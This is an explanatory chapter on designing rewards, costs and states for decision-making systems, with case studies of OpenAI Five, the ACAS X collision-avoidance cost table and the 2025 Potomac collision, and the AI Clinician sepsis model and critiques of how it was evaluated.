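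At each step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values, such as the position and health of each unit, instead of the pixels on the screen. Rendering the screen in every training game would have taken many times more computation. This hand-built state made the problem tractable, as Nashed and colleagues would expect.

The action space had up to 1,837,080 combinations of command, timing, target and location. Between 8,000 and 80,000 were available at an average step, depending on the hero. Hand-written scripts handled four other decisions: which abilities to improve, which items to buy, which items to keep ready for use, and how to control the courier that delivers them. The program could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the designers removed items that let a player control several units at once.

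The Dota 2 reward function had over 20 hand-chosen weights. Winning added 5 points, a hero's death subtracted 1, and each unit of gold added 0.006. Killing an enemy hero subtracted 0.6 points, because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. Destroying an enemy barracks added 6 points, more than winning. But every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes, so after 45 minutes a barracks was worth about 0.6.

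The designers also had to decide whether a hero should earn points for a teammate's success. They used a number τ between 0 and 1, called "team spirit":

rᵢ = (1 − τ) ρᵢ + τ ρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned alone and ρ̄ is the team's average. Suppose one hero collects 500 gold, worth 3 points, and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 2.28 points and each of the others 0.18. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.6. The designers wanted the team to win, and τ = 1 matches that goal, but sharing everything makes it hard to learn whose action earned the points. At the start of training, a team spirit (τ) of 0 worked best, and soon afterwards about 0.5 did. The designers raised it from 0.3 to 1 over the full run.

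### Which of these choices were necessary?

Berner and colleagues write that the extra rewards were important for successful training. They loosely modelled these rewards on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee didn't apply. In a smaller experiment, they based the reward only on whether the program won or lost. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-scripted player consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for the scripted player and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It needed far more experience than a program with the extra rewards, and it played the opening less well. The experiment was too small to show whether it would have caught up with longer training.

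The extra rewards may also have kept training from finding an improvement. While fixing an unrelated problem, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the new version won about 55% of games against the old one. The researchers believe training missed this change because the change left the total of the hand-weighted rewards about the same.

Other choices mattered less than the designers had expected. They had penalized heroes for leaving assigned areas of the map, because the program tended to keep all five together, but a later test found little benefit from the assignments. Training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, at least early on. The designers believe the program could have played better without the scripts, which they kept because the program was already superhuman. But when they first let the network decide when to pay to revive a dead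 hero, it did worse than the script had.

The researchers then trained a new program from scratch using the final version of their setup. This took two months and about a fifth of the original run's computation, and the new program won over 98% of its games against the original. The original run had included more than twenty major changes, many of them to what the program could observe, so much of the human contribution was finding out which setup worked.

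### The bitter lesson

A month before OpenAI Five beat the champions, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI, in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to assume that their computing power is fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical project takes, general methods can use far more of it and overtake the hand-built systems.

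The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, disputing the idea that more computation and less built-in knowledge had always worked better. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), he argued that search and learning succeeded only because people had designed the right structures for them.

The Go programs provide evidence for both sides. Human games and handcrafted features turned out to be unnecessary, as Sutton would predict. But redesigning the network added about 1,200 Elo points, and its designers understood why it suited Go. The network's calculation and the rules of Go are both the same at every point on the board.

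Brooks's argument is less persuasive as a defence of domain experts. The rules of chess vary across the board (a pawn can move two squares only from its starting row), yet almost the same design beat a program built on decades of chess expertise. The remaining human contribution was mostly knowledge of how to build learning systems, which engineers could reuse from one game to the next, and DeepMind no longer needed expert players to tell the program what a good position looks like.

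In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong accepts that scale has repeatedly won but asks how wide a range of problems this applies to.

### Beyond games

Games have three advantages that most other sequential decision problems lack. The simulator is exact because it is the same software that runs the game. Losing does no harm, so AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours. An electricity company could practise on that scale only if someone built an accurate enough simulator. Players also agree on what counts as winning.

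Even in chess, designers have to choose how much each result is worth. AlphaZero's designers scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose a player can take a certain draw or try a risky attack that wins 40% of the time and loses otherwise. The attack is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the draw is better. If a win earns 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, as in some tournaments, the attack is worth 1.2 on average, so the attack is better. With more computation, a program can find the best move under either scoring system, but it can't determine which system the tournament should use.

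In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledge that the methods behind these game programs did not transfer from simulations to real problems, whose rewards are numerous and seem ill-defined. They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the measured consequences of an action instead of an expert's judgment beforehand. If an expert scores each suggestion before anyone tries it, the system can't learn strategies that the expert underrates. Their example of success is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Formal mathematics has the same advantages as games, although a proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

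For less clear-cut goals, Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network choose and combine the signals. A user who asks to get fitter might have a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the system would adjust the formula when the user reported dissatisfaction. The designer would have to write down less knowledge, and the user's feedback could correct some bad proxies. For example, beta blockers lower resting heart rate without improving fitness, and a user who felt no fitter could report that.

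*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a direct reply, objects that the proposal doesn't explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict. The objection is strongest where a decision affects several people. A fitness assistant can ask its one user, but if a power plant learned its reward from customer satisfaction, someone would still have to decide how to weigh one neighbourhood's complaints against another's, and whether to count households that can no longer afford electricity.

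## Aircraft collision avoidance: a table of costs and an altitude limit

Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems rely on planning, with a model of how they expect aircraft and pilots to behave. They can't train a system through real collisions the way AlphaZero could train through millions of harmless losses in practice games.

Large airliners already carry an older system, TCAS. In 1986 an airliner and a small plane collided near Cerritos, California, and 82 people died. In 1989 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring TCAS in large airliners. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. When another aircraft gets close, TCAS gives a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic"), which prompts the pilots to look for it. If the two aircraft keep converging, TCAS can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction such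 as "Climb, climb" that the pilots must obey promptly.

TCAS chooses its advice with rules that engineers wrote and refined over decades. The rules have greatly reduced the risk of collisions, but they are now so complicated that engineers struggle to adapt them to new sensors and new kinds of air traffic. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory therefore worked with the FAA on a successor, ACAS X, which gets its advice by solving an MDP. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes an early design in detail.

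### Five state factors and eleven advisories

The 2013 model describes an encounter between two aircraft with five state factors.

| State factor | Range | Values on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −4,000 to 4,000 feet | 31 |
| Own vertical speed | −10,000 to 10,000 feet per minute | 25 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −10,000 to 10,000 feet per minute | 25 |
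| Time until a possible near collision | 0 to 40 seconds | 41 |
| Status of the current advisory and the pilot's response | – | 19 |

Multiplying the last column gives 15,093,125 states. The fifth factor preserves the Markov property, because a pilot who has just heard "Climb, climb" will fly differently over the next few seconds from one who has heard nothing, even if both aircraft are level now. The designers assume that a pilot responds to an initial advisory after 5 seconds, with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, and to later changes in the advice after 3 seconds, with a third of gravity.

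The system has eleven actions. One is "clear of conflict", which means giving no advisory. Two are instructions not to climb or not to descend, and two are instructions to maintain the present climb or descent. The other six are instructions to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute as a first instruction, at 1,500 with a stronger response, or at 2,500 with a stronger response. None is a turn. The designers also modelled the permitted order of advisories on TCAS, so the system can't start with a climb at 2,500 feet per minute.

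The states of real aircraft fall between the grid points. The software can't average "climb" and "descend", so it stores the expected cost of each advisory, interpolates those costs for the actual state and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. A full table would have 166 million entries, but the software leaves out combinations that the permitted order of advisories rules out.

### The price of an alert

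The designers wrote costs instead of rewards, and the computer minimizes their expected total. A near collision, meaning that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, costs 1. These are some of the other costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Alerting the pilot | 0.0025 |
| Reversing an advisory, such as from climb to descend | 0.008 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
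| Telling the pilot to change vertical speed when the aircraft are over 500 feet apart in height | 0.01 |
| The same when they are over 1,000 feet apart | 0.03 |
| Giving advisories in a prohibited order | 1 |
| Each step with no advisory | −0.000000001 |

Other costs aside, an alert lowers the total cost if it cuts the risk of a near collision by more than 0.25 percentage points. Suppose the risk is 0.6% without an alert and 0.2% with one. The expected cost is 0.006 without an alert and 0.002 + 0.0025 = 0.0045 with one, so the system alerts. If the risk without an alert were 0.4%, the expected cost of not alerting would be 0.004, which is below the unchanged 0.0045, and the system would not alert.

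*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites a Lincoln Laboratory estimate that a collision is about a tenth as likely as a near collision. By that estimate, the designers were willing to accept up to about 4,000 alerts to prevent one collision.

If the system stays silent now, it can still alert later, and the Bellman equation accounts for this. Many encounters resolve without an alert when one aircraft levels off, so waiting can be best even when the present risk looks high enough to justify an alert.

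The tiny negative cost in the last row of the table encourages the system to end an advisory once the danger has passed. Like the hints in the bicycle example, it accumulates at every step. But with one-second steps, the system would have to stay silent for 29 days to offset the cost of a single alert, so the negative cost can do little more than break ties. By contrast, the cost of 1 for a prohibited order is large enough to ban it in practice, because no advisory can reduce the risk of a near collision by more than 100 percentage points.

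### Time in place of horizontal position

The state doesn't include the two aircraft's horizontal positions or speeds. Asmar and Kochenderfer explain that including them would add several state factors, and that because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of factors, the memory and processors of the time couldn't handle the result. For example, replacing the time factor with four factors of 25 values each would increase the grid from 15 million states to 144 billion.

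The designers kept only the part of horizontal motion that matters most for vertical advice, the time until the aircraft might meet. The computer builds the table as if this time were known exactly and counted down second by second. In flight, the time is uncertain because either aircraft may turn, so the system uses its tracking data to estimate a probability for each possible time. It then averages the costs in the table, weighted by these probabilities, and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

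Suppose the table gives a conflict in 20 seconds a cost of 0.010 for silence and 0.004 for "climb". If the aircraft will pass well clear of each other, the costs are 0 for silence and 0.0025 for "climb". When the two outcomes are equally likely, the average cost is 0.005 for silence and 0.00325 for "climb", so the system issues the "climb" advisory. When the probability of a conflict is 20%, the averages are 0.002 and 0.0028, so the system waits.

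The system treats uncertainty about position and speed in the same way, whereas TCAS works from a single best estimate. But because of the shortcut, the table doesn't account for the chance that a pilot will turn ten seconds from now, so the system can respond to a turn only once it shows up in the tracking data.

### Comparisons with TCAS, and tuning

Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated two aircraft flying level and straight at each other, only one of which had a collision avoidance system. ACAS X alerted about 5 seconds later than TCAS, and over a narrower range of heights. Otherwise the two systems gave much the same advice.

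They also present two encounters in which TCAS failed. In one, TCAS alerted too late and the aircraft passed 84 feet apart vertically, compared with 585 feet under ACAS X. In the other, TCAS told the pilot to climb, then reversed the instruction just before the other aircraft slowed its own vertical speed. The aircraft passed 59 feet apart, and without TCAS the encounter would not have been a near collision. ACAS X told the pilot to climb, then to climb faster, and the gap was 430 feet. Two examples can't show how often each system fails. FAA studies that simulated a broad set of real encounters give a better measure. The NTSB reports that in these studies ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and gave 65% fewer alerts.

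An optimizer found the advice using costs that people set and repeatedly revised. Asmar and Kochenderfer chose the costs "after several iterations of tuning the logic", and added more when assessments of how the system would work in practice turned up new concerns. The alert cost of 0.0025 is therefore a setting that the analysts adjusted until the system behaved acceptably, not a measurement of how much an alert bothers a pilot. Most reward designers work by similar trial and error.

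This moved expert judgment from the rules into the costs. It also made the result harder to understand, because nobody can follow 166 million costs the way an engineer can follow a rule. The designers therefore drew charts of the most frequent advice at each height and moment of a simulated encounter. The charts helped people check that the advice was sensible, at least in the encounters that were simulated.

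### Costs added after the optimization

Some of the designers' concerns depended on facts missing from the state. For instance, pilots shouldn't get a new alert seconds after the last one ended, but the state doesn't record when that was. Adding that fact would have multiplied the size of the table, so the designers left the table unchanged and had the system add "online costs" during flight. To choose an advisory, the system looks up the costs in the table, adds any online costs that apply, and picks the advisory with the lowest total.

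Starting a new alert within 10 seconds of the last one adds 0.05 to the cost, which is 20 times the ordinary cost of an alert. Reversing an advisory within 10 seconds of giving it adds the same amount. For the first 3 seconds after the system picks up another aircraft, every advisory has an infinite cost, because the tracking takes time to settle.

The state also leaves out height above the ground. The table has the same costs for two aircraft at 30,000 feet and two at 300 feet if the five factors match. But an instruction to descend can be deadly near the ground, so the designers gave all advisories an infinite cost at low altitude. An aircraft taking off gets no advisories until it climbs through 1,100 feet, and a landing aircraft gets none after it descends through 900 feet (about 270 metres). The gap between the two limits stops advisories from switching on and off repeatedly when an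 aircraft stays near one height. TCAS uses the same two limits, so the designers of ACAS X appear to have carried them over, as they did with the permitted order of advisories.

Because the cost is infinite, no reduction in risk, even from a certain collision to none, can justify an advisory below the limit. By contrast, the designers gave "do not climb" a finite extra cost of 0.005 below about 1,100 feet, so issuing it requires a larger benefit but remains possible until the general ban begins. If they had set the cost of every climb advisory below 900 feet at 0.05 instead of infinity, the system would advise a climb whenever doing so cut the risk by more than 5.25 percentage points. The ban covers both climb and descend advisories, although only descending takes the aircraft towards the ground.

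Adding the limit afterwards also makes the table's value for waiting inaccurate. Suppose an airliner is passing 1,000 feet and descending at 750 feet per minute, so that it will reach 900 feet in 8 seconds. If waiting 10 seconds for a clearer picture has a slightly better value in the table than alerting now, the system waits, and by then the airliner is below the limit and the system can no longer give any advisory. A planner with height in its state would have compared alerting now with never alerting, and would sometimes alert sooner. Adding ten bands of height to the state would have enlarged the grid to about 150 million states.

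Below the 900-foot limit, the only action left is "clear of conflict". Asmar and Kochenderfer use this label both when the threat has gone and when the system has given no advisory. Below the limit, it therefore applies to an aircraft seconds from a collision as well as to one with no other aircraft nearby.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines was landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

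The jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, when the jet was at about 450 feet and turning to line up with the runway. Both pilots were busy with the landing, the helicopter's lights were hard to tell from the city's, and the airline trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The next step would have been a resolution advisory, but TCAS had blocked these since the jet descended through 900 feet. The crew probably saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

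The NTSB found that TCAS had worked as designed. It judged that the crew would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory, which might have prevented the collision. It also found that many of the airline's pilots didn't know about the limit. Investigators asked five of them at what height resolution advisories stop, and only one knew.

No aircraft was flying with ACAS Xa at the time of this accident, so no MDP played a part in it. The system's technical standard dates from 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system that they couldn't certify for Europe. No rule requires airlines to replace TCAS. ACAS Xa has the same limits as TCAS, so it would not have given a resolution advisory either. In simulations of the accident, it gave the traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier than TCAS but gave no instruction to manoeuvre.

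According to an NTSB footnote, the limit dates from early in TCAS's development, when aircraft waiting on the ground to take off set off resolution advisories in aircraft that were landing. The equipment of the time could not detect that the waiting aircraft were on the ground, so the developers blocked all resolution advisories near the ground. Newer Mode S transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground or in the air, so such alerts can be filtered out, but the limits "were never adjusted". The helicopter's transponder was replying in Mode S when the helicopter collided with the jet.

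The low-altitude ban thus reflected an assumption about older transponders. As with the power plant's missing NORMAL price, better optimization could not have revealed the problem, because the system ignores its table below 900 feet.

The limit was only one factor among many. The NTSB lists the limitations of the alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor, and puts other failures first:

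- The FAA had placed a helicopter route so close to the approach to the runway that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. That is closer vertically than the 100 feet in the definition of a near collision. The FAA could produce no record of the annual reviews that its own rules required.
- Controllers relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another, and the helicopter crew said they had the jet in sight without having positively identified it.
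- One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners under a heavy workload, and neither crew received a safety alert.
- The Army had not made sure that its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. The helicopter was above the maximum height for the route, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

Radar records had provided warnings for years. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an airliner 348 times. In March 2025 the FAA removed the relevant section of the route from its charts, which addresses this hazard more directly than any change to the software.

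### What a lower limit would have done

Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident for the NTSB with different equipment and limits. It ran each version at least 100 times with varying errors in the tracking data. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed resolution advisories after 5 seconds, the same delay as in the 2013 model.

| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near collision |
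|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with the limit lowered to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with the limit lowered to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

In this encounter, the altitude limit mattered more than the method of choosing advice. Under the current limit, neither system could tell the jet's pilots to manoeuvre. With a lower limit, even the old rules removed about two-thirds of the risk, and the optimized table removed most of the rest.

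ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, is still in development. Below 200 feet the draft version only tracks other aircraft, so in some runs it gave no alert. Lincoln Laboratory expects a much larger benefit if that limit falls to 100 feet. The present figure may overstate the current design's benefit, because the Black Hawk was flying above the route's 200-foot maximum, which gave the simulated system more opportunity to work. A helicopter that obeyed the maximum would have stayed at or below the height where ACAS Xr stops giving advice.

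These results depend on pilots responding correctly every time, at night and in a low turn. They also come from an encounter that ended in a collision, so they can't show how often a lower altitude limit would interrupt an otherwise safe landing.

### The case for keeping a limit

The main argument for the altitude limit is that it reduces unnecessary resolution advisories. Near a busy airport, aircraft often pass close together on purpose, with one pilot keeping the other aircraft in sight. TCAS doesn't account for these arrangements, so it frequently gives advisories that pilots and controllers consider unnecessary. Even with the present limits, aircraft within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National received about 15 resolution advisories a month between April 2023 and March 2025. Helicopters and airliners there came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390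 times a month, so a lower limit could produce many more advisories.

An unnecessary advisory close to the runway is also more disruptive than one at cruising altitude. The crew has to abandon the landing, climb into airspace where the controller may not expect them, and fly the approach again. If this happens often, pilots may distrust the system and hesitate when the danger is real.

Under the costs in ACAS X, a lower altitude limit would be worthwhile if it prevented at least one near collision for every 400 extra alerts, assuming a low-altitude alert does no more harm than any other. If such an alert were four times as harmful, the lower limit would have to prevent one for every 100. Engineers could estimate the number of extra alerts by replaying recorded landings. Pilots, controllers and regulators would have to judge how much harm each alert does, and designers avoid that judgment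 when they set an infinite cost.

In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) of NASA report the views of 12 airline and business jet pilots on the altitude limits. In video sessions of about four hours, the pilots discussed 11 scenarios, some with the present limits and others with proposed limits of 500 feet for landing and 400 feet for take-off. All 12 wanted the present limits changed and said they would have obeyed the advisories in the scenarios. They rated the workload on approach in clear weather about 8% higher with the lower limits, but did not see this as a serious objection when the threat was real.

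The pilots also worried about a resolution advisory changing to a traffic advisory as the aircraft drops below the limit. They are trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory, so the change can make it seem that the danger is over. They recommended letting an active resolution advisory continue below the limit. The designers could do this by applying the ban only to new advisories, without changing the height of the limit.

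Rorie and Sadler acknowledge that the study is weak evidence on the central question. None of the scenarios contained an unnecessary alert. The researchers recruited pilots who were easy to reach and presented the sessions as a response to the Washington collision, which probably made the pilots more favourable to low-altitude alerts. The pilots supported these alerts only if they did not cause a large increase in unnecessary alerts, and asked for further study.

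They also did not agree on a number. Of the 11 who suggested a limit for landing, seven chose 500 feet, and the other answers ranged from 800 feet to no limit. A limit of 500 feet might not have helped over the Potomac. The jet was already at about 450 feet when TCAS gave its traffic advisory, so TCAS would still have blocked any resolution advisory that followed. ACAS Xa's earlier traffic advisory would have come at a little over 500 feet, leaving at most a few seconds above the limit for an instruction to climb. The NTSB's figure of more than 90% is for a limit of 300 feet.

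### Who can change it

In January 2026 the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether it could safely lower the limits in ACAS Xa and, if so, to require the revised system on every aircraft that must now carry TCAS. It also recommended ACAS X in its present form for those aircraft, and ACAS Xr for helicopters near the busiest airports once the standard is ready. RTCA, which develops technical standards for aviation equipment, is responsible for that standard. Rorie and Sadler presented their results to an RTCA team on low-altitude advisories in March 2026, when the team had not yet settled on a recommendation.

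Congress has mostly asked for more analysis. The NTSB criticized an early House bill for requiring only a study of whether lower limits were feasible, with the results going to a committee that would advise the FAA. According to a summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026), the revised bill gave the FAA 180 days to evaluate the hazards and safety benefits of changing the limits. The House passed its bill in April 2026, but the Senate had already passed a different one.

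*Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) describes a compromise that negotiators announced on 7 December 2026. Aircraft that must broadcast their position in US airspace would also have to receive other aircraft's broadcast positions by the end of 2031. The FAA would have to write a plan for advancing ACAS X, partly to improve protection at low altitude. Both chambers still have to vote on the bill, and a plan would not by itself change the 900-foot limit.

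## Sepsis treatment: patients sorted into 750 states

The designers of ACAS X could write down how aircraft move and how soon pilots respond. Nobody has a comparable model of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Designers of a treatment plan have to estimate the transition function from hospital records, and they can't experiment on patients to fill gaps in those records.

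Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics. To keep blood flowing to the organs, they also give intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) describes the traditional approach as aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluids until they stop helping, and then starting vasopressors. But doctors disagree about the right target and balance of the two treatments. When fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock, and over 40% of these patients die in hospital.

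*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) models sepsis treatment as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its system, the AI Clinician, recommends a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressors every four hours.

### From hospital records to a policy

The designers built the model from 13,666 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They used another 3,417 from the same hospital to pick the best of 500 versions, and tested that version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals.

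The designers took 48 variables for each patient, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. They summarized up to 72 hours of data in four-hour steps, so a stay has at most 18 steps. This assumes that little of importance happens within four hours. Jeter, Josef and colleagues criticized the system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They point out that blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor within a single step. The summary then shows a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor, and the system could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the designers agreed that four hours is coarse and called it an initial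 compromise between the data available and the ability to model rapid changes.

Even if each of the 48 variables could only be high or low, there would be 2⁴⁸ states, or about 281 trillion. The designers reduced these to 750 with k-means clustering. The algorithm places 750 centres among the patient records, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps. A new patient gets the state whose centre is nearest. The designers wanted many states so that they could distinguish between patients, but stayed below 1,000 because more would have left some states with very few records.

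The clustering assumes that patients with similar measurements need the same treatment. The designers put the variables on a common scale, so a measurement that matters greatly for choosing a vasopressor dose has no more influence on the distance between patients than one that hardly matters. The Markov property adds the assumption that a recovering patient and a deteriorating one have the same prospects if they are in the same state. The designers checked that the time patients spent in each state fitted the pattern this property implies, but that tests only one of its consequences.

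The system has 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluids with five of vasopressors. For each, one level is no treatment, and the other four each cover a quarter of the doses that doctors gave. The highest fluid level is anything above 530 millilitres in four hours, so 600 millilitres and three litres fall in the same level. The designers converted different vasopressors into equivalent doses of one drug, norepinephrine, and left out antibiotics, surgery and every other treatment. They explain that including these would have required a much larger dataset.

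The reward is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and -100 if the patient dies, with a discount factor of 0.99. No other outcome affects the reward, so it is the same for a survivor with permanent kidney damage as for one who recovers fully. For the test hospitals, which had no 90-day records, the designers used survival to the end of the hospital stay instead.

To estimate the transition function, the designers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. They then used policy iteration, a planning method that starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it. The method then switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

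The result is optimal for the model, but the model is based on few observations of each state–action pair. There are 750 × 25 = 18,750 pairs and at most 246,000 four-hour steps in the training records, or about 13 steps per pair. The steps are also spread unevenly across the actions. In the test hospitals, patients were on vasopressors only 17% of the time. If the same was true in Boston, each of the 20 actions that include a vasopressor had fewer than three observations per state on average.

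### The estimated benefit

The designers estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy in the test hospitals at 84.5, on the scale from −100 to 100, and the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9. The policy called for less fluid than the doctors gave, and for vasopressors 30% of the time.

Because nobody had treated a patient according to this policy, the designers estimated its value from records of what doctors did. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to stays in which the doctors acted as the policy would. At each step, the method divides the probability of the doctor's action under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' usual practice. It then multiplies these ratios across the stay to get the weight. The designers had the policy take its preferred action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so that one disagreement would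 not reduce a stay's weight to zero.

A single disagreement still reduces the weight a great deal. Suppose doctors in some state choose the policy's dose half the time and a certain other dose a quarter of the time. Agreement multiplies the weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the policy's remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, the other dose multiplies the weight by about 0.0017, so the stay counts about 1,200 times less than it would if the doctor had agreed. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time at every step, they would agree on all 18 steps in one stay out of 262,144, and the test had fewer than a third that many stays. Patients actually received close to the suggested amount of fluid only about 36% of the time.

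The discount factor gives a rough check on the result. A reward of 100 points after 17 further steps is worth 84.3. In the test hospitals 16.4% of patients died, so if most stays lasted the full 72 hours, the doctors' policy should be worth about (0.836 − 0.164) × 84.3 = 56.6, which is close to the estimate of 56.9. By the same calculation, a value of 84.5 means that practically every patient survives. No change in fluids and vasopressors is likely to achieve that, so the estimate of 84.5 probably depends on a small number of heavily weighted stays that ended in survival.

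The designers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. But stable patients who need little treatment are likely both to survive and to receive close to the recommended dose, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison also averaged doses over the whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as having received the recommended dose, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge in their reply.

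### Why giving no drugs scored so well

The designers had estimated the value of a policy that never gives either treatment. Jeter and colleagues noticed that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They attributed this to the evaluation method. Some very sick patients die despite good treatment, and these deaths lower the doctors' score. If the policy being evaluated would have treated those patients differently, their stays get almost no weight, so their deaths barely lower its score.

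Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug score is meaningless, because importance sampling discards every patient who received a drug and leaves only the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. It recommends more vasopressors than doctors give, whereas a system strongly biased towards healthy, untreated patients would mostly recommend no drugs.

They are right that the two policies are very different. But their explanation means the method can rank withholding treatment from everyone above ordinary care, so a high score can't establish that another policy is safe. The AI Clinician's score is also based on the patients whose doctors happened to agree with it, and nobody knows how those patients differ from the rest.

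Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They show a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while their version recommended no treatment. The AI Clinician's designers objected that this version was a different model trained on a fraction of the data, and that the example was a single hand-picked case. They added that the patient's real doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little increase in vasopressors, so some external factor probably explained the case. This defence is fair, but whatever the doctors knew was missing from the data, so a system trained on such records can't learn the reasons for their decisions.

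The designers stressed that their work was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and that the 2018 paper had called for clinical trials. The university's press release, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, had said the system was found "to predict the best treatment strategy for patients".

### When patients who differ share a state

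Leaving a factor out of the state can make a helpful drug look harmful. In an invented example, 1,000 patients share a state, but half have mild sepsis and half have severe sepsis. The drug reduces the death rate from 10% to 6% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors can see who is severely ill, and they give the drug to 90% of the severe cases but only 10% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
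|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, no drug | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Mild, drug | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Severe, no drug | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Severe, drug | 450 | 180 | 40% |
| **All, no drug** | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| **All, drug** | 500 | 183 | 36.6% |

The model has only the last two rows, because the state doesn't include severity. With 100 points for survival and −100 for death, withholding the drug appears to be worth 72 points and giving it 26.8. The model's best policy is therefore to treat nobody, with a predicted death rate of 14%. If a hospital followed this policy, 300 of the 1,000 patients would die, compared with 253 under the doctors and 230 if everyone received the drug. Severity confounds the comparison because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

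Importance sampling gives the same wrong estimate if it uses the same states. Doctors treated half of the patients in this state, so every untreated patient gets the same weight, and the estimated death rate without the drug is again 14%. If the state included severity, each untreated mild patient would count as 1.1 patients and each untreated severe patient as ten. The estimate would then be the correct 300 deaths, but 250 of them would be based on the records of only 50 untreated severe patients.

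In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues offered a check that has the same weakness. They simulated 2.5 million stays in their model under the doctors' policy and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. But a model can match the results of the doctors' decisions and still be wrong about the results of different ones. The invented model would also pass this test, because with half the patients treated it predicts a death rate of 25.3%, exactly the rate that occurred.

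Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found signs of this problem in the Boston records. When they clustered patients on ordinary measurements, some states included patients both with and without septic shock, and doctors had given the two groups very different vasopressor doses. The doctors were evidently using information that the states lacked. Liu and colleagues therefore weighted the measurements before clustering, to favour the combinations most closely related to treatments, diagnoses and deaths. Patients with and without shock then shared a state less often, and those who did share one had received similar doses.

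This is a better way to choose states than giving every variable the same influence, but it can only use what the hospital recorded. For example, the AI Clinician's data don't include how ill the patient looked to an experienced nurse.

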